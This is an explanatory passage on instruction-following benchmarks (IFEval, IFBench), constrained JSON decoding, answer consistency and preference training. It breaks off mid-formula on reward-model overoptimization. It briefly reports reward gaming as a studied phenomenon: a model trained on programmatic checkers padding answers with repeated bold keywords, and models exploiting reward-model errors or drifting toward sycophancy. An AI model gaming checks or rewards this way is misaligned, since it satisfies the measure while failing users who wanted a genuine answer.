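Overall ratings like these don't show whether a model followed a particular instruction. Whether it followed some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", is a matter of opinion, but a short program can check others. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval, a benchmark that uses 25 types of instructions a program can check. It has 541 prompts, each containing at least one of these instructions.

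Every instruction type has its own checker, which takes the answer and returns true or false. The checker for "answer with at least 400 words" counts the words, and the one for "exactly 5 bullet points" counts the lines that begin with a bullet. No person or model judges the answer, so the same answer always gets the same result.

The checkers can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last five words in bold. Many chat programs use markdown, a text format that marks bold phrases with asterisks. A checker that looks for the exact sentence returns false because of the asterisks, although most users would be satisfied.

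IFEval reports two scores. For the strict score, a program checks the answer as written. For the loose score, it also checks the answer without its asterisks, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes. That makes eight versions including the original, and the answer passes if any of them does. Removing the first line prevents an introduction like "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it may also let an answer that exceeds a word limit pass.

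Neither score measures anything the checker doesn't look for. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The example answer names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but it passes because it is under the word limit, so an answer of the same length that named someone else would pass too.

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction. To test this, they wrote 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and added them to 300 real user prompts. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. The task was the same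 except for the new types of instruction, so much of the skill IFEval had measured was familiarity with its list.

A checker can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained several models this way, on IFEval's instructions and 29 others that are not in IFBench. The table gives their results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, uses a model judge to compare answers to ordinary requests.

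| Training of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from checkers and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With checkers alone, the model got much better at meeting conditions and worse at answering. In an extreme case, the prompt combined a mathematics problem about the price of flowers with requirements for at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

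To prevent this, the researchers gave answers that satisfied the checker an extra point if a reward model also scored them above 7, and subtracted half a point otherwise. This restored most of the general quality but cut the improvement on unfamiliar conditions from 19 points to less than 5. The checker and the reward model evidently conflict, and combining them this way did not satisfy both.

IFBench scores have since risen a lot. In late November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3 percent, for xAI's Grok 4.3. Some of the rise may again come from familiarity with the 58 conditions, which have been public since 2025.

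Models rank differently on instruction following than on general ability. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index in May but scored below 59 percent on IFBench, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 78 percent. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says this is because developers put most of their post-training into coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following.

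IFBench also leaves out much of what users ask for. *LIFT* (2026) classifies IFBench's conditions as global, meaning they apply to the whole answer. But a user may want only the second paragraph to be short, or may care less about that paragraph's length than about whether it mentions a medicine's side effects.

### Several conditions at once

Meeting many conditions at once is much harder than meeting any one of them. If a model meets each of ten conditions 95 percent of the time and the failures are independent, it meets all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To meet all ten 95 percent of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.5 percent of the time.

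In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 conditions, drawn from 36 types. One prompt asks for an essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using only words of one to eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". This prompt shows how artificial such tests can be, since "renewable" contains the banned letter.

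Failures on different conditions were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. But the model's success on each condition did not stay fixed, as it does in the calculation above. For k conditions, the average success rate per condition was about

72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so it fell from 72 percent for a single condition to 41 percent for eight. The models met all eight only 5.7 percent of the time.

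That figure is low, but it is higher than the result of multiplying 0.41 by itself eight times, which is less than 0.1 percent. Pooling models of very different strength can explain much of the gap. Suppose one model in five meets each condition 80 percent of the time and the other four do so 31 percent of the time. The average is still 41 percent, but the strong model meets all eight conditions 17 percent of the time, which alone brings the group's average to 3.4 percent. An estimate of how often a product will meet a list of conditions should therefore use the success rates of the model in that product.

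GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, met all the conditions more than half the time until there were seven of them. For 12 of the 15 models, the success rate fell below half with three or fewer conditions. Each added condition reduced success about twice as much on conditions that a model has to track throughout the answer, such as an exact number of paragraphs, as on conditions about word choice.

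Planning the answer first did not help. Letting a model correct its answer, or giving it five attempts and keeping the best, raised the limit by only one or two conditions. If attempts failed independently, a model with a 40 percent chance of success on each attempt would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five. The small benefit therefore suggests that a model tends to fail on the same conditions each time.

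*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models meet conditions that users add during a conversation. Each of its 1,245 tasks contains one to three conditions from IFBench, spread over four to ten user messages, and a program checks only the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models tested, meeting every condition in 48.4 percent of tasks. The newest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, were not included.

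Models violated conditions the user set early on no more often than recent ones, and the length of the conversation had no detectable effect. But with three conditions, most models succeeded only about a third as often as with one. A model that met a single condition 41 percent of the time would meet all three about 14 percent of the time, twice the 7 percent expected if the conditions were independent. The selection of tasks may contribute to this difference, since the researchers discarded every task that a strong model failed in eight attempts, which probably removed the hardest combinations.

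Reasoning before answering raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22 to 38 percent. Xu and colleagues also tested conditions such as tone and intended audience, and used a model to judge them. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on these conditions instead of Gemini, so a model that is good at counting words is not necessarily the best at writing for a given audience.

### Formats for programs and formats for readers

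Strict and loose scores suit different users. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an answer that begins "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correctly formatted JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. This answer passes the loose test but fails the strict one. A person would ignore the first line, but a program that expects only JSON would report an error.

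A program might receive the year of the first moon landing as the JSON object `{"year": 1969}`. This suits a program that sorts events by date, but it is a poor reply to a child who asked about the moon. Output meant for a program has to match a specification exactly, and software can check that it does. Whether people find a list or two paragraphs clearer depends on the reader and the subject.

Constrained decoding can guarantee correct JSON, within limits, whereas fine-tuning only makes it likely. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the permitted structure. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of all others to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest to add up to one. The decoder then picks the next token from those that remain.

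Suppose the schema requires one field called "year" that contains a whole number. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each piece counts as one token.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed next | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Sure 60%, { 30%, The 10% | { | { 100% |
| `{` | "year" 90%, "date" 10% | "year" | "year" 100% |
| `{"year"` | : 100% | : | : 100% |
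| `{"year":` | 1969 55%, "1969" 35%, 1968 5%, unknown 5% | whole numbers | 1969 92%, 1968 8% |
| `{"year": 1969` | } 100% | a digit or } | } 100% |

Without the mask, the model would write the correct object with probability 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.55, or 15 percent. Most of the time it would begin with "Sure" or "The" and perhaps give the right year in a sentence that the program can't read. With the mask, the probability is 92 percent.

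Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can only help in cases like this. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t along the path to the correct answer. Then

probability with the mask = probability without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z value can exceed 1, so the division can't lower the probability. In the example, the Z values are 0.30, 0.90, 1, 0.60 and 1. Their product is 0.162, and 0.1485 / 0.162 gives the 92 percent.

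The proof requires that the schema allows the correct answer. If someone asks for the year of the first crewed landing on Mars, the correct answer is that there hasn't been one, but this schema accepts only a number, so the mask removes "unknown" and the model has to invent a year. A developer can avoid this by allowing an empty value. Even with a good schema, the mask guarantees only the answer's form. If the question is about the first crewed Moon landing, the mask allows 1968 as well as the correct year, 1969. The output may also never finish, because the model can keep repeating a list entry without breaking the rules of JSON. If it reaches the length limit before the closing bracket, the program can't read the output.

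### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues' proof also requires that the model has done the same reasoning with or without the mask. This condition has been in dispute since 2024, when Tam and others reported that models solved problems less well when they had to reason inside a JSON structure. Later studies confirmed the loss of accuracy, but some attributed it to the masking and others to the prompts, since a request for JSON is usually worded differently from a request for a free answer.

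*The Constraint Tax* (2026) gives a reason to expect rigid output schemas to make answers worse, especially in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Such a model may need to write down its intermediate steps, but a rigid schema leaves no place for them except in fields designed for software. The model can then produce a valid object that contains a wrong answer, which is worrying because no error message reveals the problem.

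To separate the causes, Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked decoding with the same prompt and the same required format. One task was to join the last letters of several names. In the two-step method, a model reasons freely in ordinary language, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the answer. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Reasons inside JSON, masked | Reasons freely, extraction unmasked | Reasons freely, extraction masked |
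|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 69.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 | 62.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6 | 84.1 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0 | 86.8 | 89.9 |

Masking the extraction step improved all six results, by about 3 to 6 points. Part of this gain comes from the schema, which can rule out answers of the wrong type or length as well as broken syntax. According to the researchers, differences in prompts and formats explain most of the harm that others had reported. Prompts made a large difference. For the two largest Qwen3.5 models in the table, accuracy inside JSON had a standard deviation of 27 to 28 points across prompts and repeated runs.

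The same table shows that the format itself can hurt performance. Four of the six models did clearly worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely, although Qwen3-8B did better. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two-step method has the help of a much larger model. Both sides of the dispute could still be right, in that masking does no harm once the model has worked out its answer, but having to reason inside a rigid structure sometimes makes the answer worse.

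Developers can avoid the problem by letting the model reason in ordinary text and turning on the mask only for the final object. If everything has to fit in one object, the reasoning field should come before the answer field. The model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't improve it.

### Lists, headings and dashes

Human readers usually complain about too much formatting. Chat models put headings and bullet points into answers that needed two paragraphs, and some use em dashes so often that many readers take them as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Without further instructions, GPT-4.1 used about six headings, lists or bold phrases per 1,000 words, and GPT-5.4 used none.

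Freeburg then asked for flowing prose without markdown. Eleven models stopped using markdown completely, and Claude Haiku 3.5 still used it about once per 1,000 words. A single plain request was enough to remove headings and lists, at least in a short essay with no other conditions.

Em dashes were harder to get rid of. For four of the models, Freeburg added a third version of the request that also said "Do not use em dashes." The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words:

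| Request | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

An em dash is ordinary punctuation, so a model that keeps using it after being asked to avoid markdown has not disobeyed. Only the last row, where the prompt banned em dashes, tests obedience. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 failed that test, and GPT-4.1 still used seven em dashes per 1,000 words in essays of about 5,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none.

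Freeburg argues that models learn from markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and keep doing so in prose because the em dash is allowed there. The evidence for this is thin. The base model of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, well below the average of 3.23 in eight published human essays. The post-trained version used none. Freeburg mentions two other possible sources, digitized nineteenth-century books and raters who find prose with em dashes intelligent, and admits that the markdown theory is hard to refute. The large differences between companies suggest that post-training largely determines how often a model uses the dash.

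Next-token loss would barely register such a habit. Suppose an essay of 1,300 tokens has 100 places where a dash could go. People put one there 3 percent of the time, and the model expects one 10 percent of the time, so it writes ten dashes where people would write three. The extra loss at each of these places is

0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.10) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.90) ≈ 0.037 nats

which adds less than 0.003 nats per token over the whole essay. A reader may notice the dashes in the first paragraph.

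OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if users asked for this in their custom instructions, a set of standing preferences. Until then, ChatGPT had used them even when asked not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. heise's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI did not remove em dashes from answers given without that instruction. Gizmodo reported that some users who replied to Altman still got em dashes with the instruction in place.

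## Giving the same answer to the same question

If a model follows an instruction nine times out of ten, the user cannot predict which attempt will fail. Next-token training does little to prevent this, because the loss scores each text separately and does not compare the model's answers to two prompts.

### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose people ask a model whether decaf coffee contains caffeine. The right answer is yes, usually a few milligrams per cup. The model can be inconsistent about this in four ways:

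| Consistency | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Across repeated runs | The same prompt gets the answer yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. |
| Across wordings and layouts | The model answers yes to "Does decaf contain caffeine?" and also to "Is decaf free of caffeine?" |
| Across the turns of a conversation | The model recommends decaf if the user first asks for an evening drink and then mentions having to avoid all caffeine, but not if one message contains both facts. |
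| Among the model's own statements | The model explains that decaf contains caffeine and later lists it among caffeine-free drinks. |

No term in the loss combines the answers to two different prompts, so the loss doesn't directly reward a model for making them agree. Suppose the answer to the caffeine question is yes on 70 percent of the web pages that answer it and no on the other 30 percent. The loss is lowest, at an average of 0.61 nats, when the model matches those proportions. If the model gave yes, the right answer, a probability of 0.99, its loss would rise to 1.39 nats. At temperature 1, two runs of the model that matches the proportions agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent.

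A model that predicts text well will also answer a question differently when the wording changes, because the wording is evidence of what kind of page the question comes from. A question about "residual caffeine in decaffeinated coffee" probably comes from a page by someone who knows the subject, while a casual version may come from a forum where half the replies are wrong.

The loss does connect statements within one text, because the model predicts each token from everything before it. Writers rarely contradict themselves within a few sentences, so training favors continuations that fit what came earlier. But a model may also stay consistent with its own mistakes, as the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment showed.

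### Succeeding every time

If a model is right 90 percent of the time and its runs are independent, it is right in all of eight runs with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at each task and succeeds in c of them, the estimates are

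pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if a model succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, there are six ways to choose two attempts. Three of these pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for the task is 0.5. No pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1.

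*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on the benchmark's retail tasks 61 percent of the time on one attempt and 25 percent of the time on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2 percent of the time. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks, while it completed others reliably.

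Newer models show the same pattern. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order, and used a program to check the resulting records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of single attempts and Kimi-K3 on 57.4 percent. They succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5 and 17.6 percent of the tasks, respectively, so a nine-point difference became a 30-point one. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89 percent of the tasks but every time on only 11 percent. The first rate matters when a user can check the result and try again, and the second when the agent runs unattended.

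### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of closely related tasks, not rewordings of a single question. To pass a family under the strict measure, a model has to solve all four prompts on repeated tries.

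The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. Under the strict measure, they passed 86 percent of the families on average, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. They passed every family when one success in several tries was enough. The difference between the strict and lenient measures was much larger for weaker models. One of them could solve nearly every family given several tries, but solved fewer than one in five consistently.

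The strict score is low partly because it combines so many attempts. If each try had a 97 percent chance of success, two independent tries at each of four prompts would all succeed only 78 percent of the time. The best models scored higher than that, which again suggests that their errors were concentrated in certain tasks.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Most of the prompts also include a picture, and visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Familiarity with the questions is less of a concern than it was with IFEval because 432 of the 544 prompts are private, as Rojas (2026) reports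 in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

### Consistent, correct and calibrated

A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Its pass^k on that question is zero for every k, because pass^k measures consistency and correctness together. To measure consistency separately, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the formula

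outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. The model that always answers Sydney is badly calibrated if its reported confidence is 99 percent.

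A model can also be calibrated and still give different answers to the same question. A person who is 70 percent sure of an answer will usually give that answer every time and mention the doubt. A model that samples at temperature 1 may give that answer in 70 percent of runs and another in the rest. Its probabilities may be exactly right, but a user who asks once sees only one answer, with no sign that the model could have given the other.

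Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, but outcome consistency remained low even in the best of them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a small model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect score.

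### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero for the models that allow it. In theory, those models should then always produce the same text from the same prompt, but their results still varied.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

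A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute its probabilities. To save time, a server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the software adds the numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at different times. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable, and the texts may differ completely from that point on.

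He tested this by sending a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

He points out that an identical batch gives an identical result every time, and that a typical model's calculations don't depend on the order in which a graphics chip's parallel processors finish their work. Many engineers had blamed that order, which can be unpredictable, for the differing answers. When he replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short texts in a separate test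 with a smaller model.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics chips can also change the output at temperature zero. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and then a different final answer.

Most readers don't need identical text. An answer that says Feynman was born in Queens agrees with one that says New York City, because Queens is part of the city. Removing all the randomness also doesn't ensure that users who phrase a question differently get the same answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 52 percent for one wording of a yes-or-no question and 48 percent for another. The two wordings produce almost the same mix of answers at temperature 1, but always produce opposite answers at temperature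 0.

### The same question in other words

Early chat models were very sensitive to how users laid out and worded a prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar results for paraphrases. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best wording of a prompt scored up to 45 points higher than the worst. A study of 20 models on 39 tasks found that changing the wording could change which model scored highest, so a benchmark that uses one wording may rank models incorrectly.

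Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) mentions an argument by Hua and others that rigid answer matching exaggerates it. If a checker accepts only "B", a layout that leads the model to write "The answer is B" will appear to lower its accuracy. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this with 140,000 answers from four models, in which much of the difference in accuracy between layouts correlated with whether a program could extract an answer at all. The sensitivity still matters to a developer whose software has to read the output, but a human reader can infer little from it about whether the model would choose a different answer.

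Newer models are less sensitive to rewording, but it still affects them. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". The latest models generally did somewhat better than older ones, but the differences among models were large. Most models handled technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, better than reworded requests.

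Their measure divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original prompts, capped at 1, so it can miss inconsistency that cancels out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings. The ratio is 1, but the results could differ on up to 40 questions, with 20 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal these changes.

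*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with human survey respondents. When a question about values was paraphrased, people gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did. Many current models may therefore respond consistently to paraphrases of a simple question that has a few fixed answers, even if they still have trouble when someone rewords a long task.

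In the same benchmark, Scout repeated its answers to identical personality questions more reliably than people did, but it also agreed more often with both statements in an opposing pair. Such a pair might be "I like to be alone" and "I dislike being alone". Scout would therefore appear more consistent than people on a test that only repeats questions.

### One request over several messages

Users often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how this affects the answers by splitting complete requests into pieces. One request asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then reveals one more fact per message. The melting comes last in the written list of facts.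 A model that answers before learning about it will get three hours (60 / 20). The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

In more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models did six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summaries. Their scores were 39 percent lower on average when the request came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95 percent of their original score, so rewording the request explains little of the loss.

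Each model attempted each request ten times, which let Laban and Hayashi separate lost ability from lost consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a request, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent in the split conversations, while unreliability more than doubled. On average, a model's good and bad runs of the same request were 50 points apart.

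Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversations than in single messages. For GPT-4o, going from temperature 1 to 0 reduced unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when a single message contained the complete request. In conversations, unreliability stayed around 30 points even when the simulated user was also at temperature 0. A small difference in an early reply changes what the user writes next, so repeated runs of the same conversation can differ more with each turn.

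Models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that solution after the user had added facts that contradicted it. The results for GPT-4o on four of the tasks show how much the earlier messages matter:

| How GPT-4o got the information | Score |
|---|---|
| The original request in one message | 93.0 |
| The pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
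| In pieces, followed by a message that restated them all | 76.6 |
| In pieces, with every message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |

The message that restated everything at the end of a conversation contained the same information as the list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. Something earlier in the conversation evidently lowered the score, most likely the model's own previous attempts. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to collect the requirements and start a new conversation.

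In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and using more pieces, up to eight, made little further difference. This fits the later finding by Xu and colleagues that longer conversations did not make models worse at meeting a user's conditions.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to calling the models unreliable. They argue that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants from an incomplete request. The high scores for the single list support the claim that the models have the ability. The distinction makes little difference to the user, since the same facts lead to a good answer in one case and a poor one in the other.

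### Voting and training for agreement

Developers can make answers more consistent without changing the model by using majority voting, which means running the model several times on the same question and taking the most common answer. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and its runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right 99.1 percent of the time. Eight such votes are all right 93 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for eight single runs. Voting with five runs takes five times as much computation.

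Voting makes the usual answer more common, whether or not it is right. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one only 20 percent of the time, a majority vote of five runs is right only 6 percent of the time. Two such votes agree with each other 89 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for two single runs, so voting makes the answers more consistent but less accurate. Because failures are concentrated in particular tasks, voting will help on many tasks and hurt on some. It also requires answers that a program can compare, which is easy for numbers but not for essays, and it does not suit an agent that issues refunds unless the agent can first practice on a copy of the records.

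Consistency training changes the model instead, by adding the link between prompts that next-token loss lacks. In a simple version, the developer takes two prompts, x and x′, that should get the same answer, and trains on

next-token loss + λ × D(x, x′)

where D measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between the two prompts, and λ sets how much weight this difference gets. D is zero when the probabilities match, even if both favor the same wrong answer, so the training also needs something to keep the answers correct.

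One solution is to train a model to respond to a prompt as it would to a version that works better. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) does this for requests that come in pieces, training models to respond as they would to the complete request. The same model is both teacher and student, with the teacher seeing the complete request and the student seeing the pieces. The method therefore needs no stronger model, which is useful because, as the researchers note, even leading models have the problem. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance on requests that came in pieces. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) applies a related idea to question formats by training on multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions of the same question.

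### When answers should vary

Someone who asks for a slogan ten times probably wants ten different slogans. Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking the same steps on every run may be undesirable in creative work, and suggest leaving the measure of this out of the consistency score for such work. Best-of-N also needs variation, because a scorer can't pick a better draft from five identical ones.

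Variation matters for a different reason when researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, reversing the order of the answer options in a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one option by 4.4 points. It lowered the share by 0.3 points for OpenAI's model and 10.6 points for Mistral's, and had no effect on Scout's. A model whose answers don't depend on the order is a better source of facts but a poor substitute for human respondents.

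Even in creative work, users want only some things to change from one answer to the next. A shop that asks for slogans of at most six words wants new wording each time, but every slogan should stay within the limit and none should promise a discount the shop does not offer.

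## Training on human preferences, and the errors it adds

Preference training optimizes directly for what people like, so it can penalize a muddled explanation even when the muddle barely affects next-token loss. But people can't rate every answer written during training, so a reward model usually scores answers in their place. Its scores are another proxy, and the language model learns the reward model's mistakes too.

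### From comparisons to a reward

Raters usually compare answers, but the training program needs a number for each one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the prompt x, then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5, it predicts an 82 percent chance that a rater chooses A. Its loss on this pair is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, if the rater chooses A, and 1.70 if the rater chooses B. This is cross-entropy again, with two possible outcomes instead of 50,000. A single score has no meaning on its own, because only the difference between scores for the same prompt matters.

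A single score also hides disagreement. If 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A.

The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Training tries to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a backward divergence, which developers can compute here because the starting model gives a probability for any text.

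In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study what preference training does to a model's behavior:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Here is what the formula does to three invented answers:

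| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 2 | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Adequate | 1 | 60% | 66% | 10% |
| Off the point | −1 | 30% | 4% | 0.002% |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.90 |

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to do without the separate reward model. The formula above gives the trained model for any reward, so one can also solve it for the reward, a derivation that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

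r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the last term cancels because both answers have the same prompt, so the loss depends only on how far training has changed the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. With β = 0.1, the loss on a pair starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.53 if the chosen answer becomes 20 times as probable and the rejected one half as probable. But it also falls, to 0.62, if the chosen answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, but may still make the chosen answer less probable than it was before.

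### When the score rises and quality falls

A language model can raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the balance between the two shifts. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

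The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

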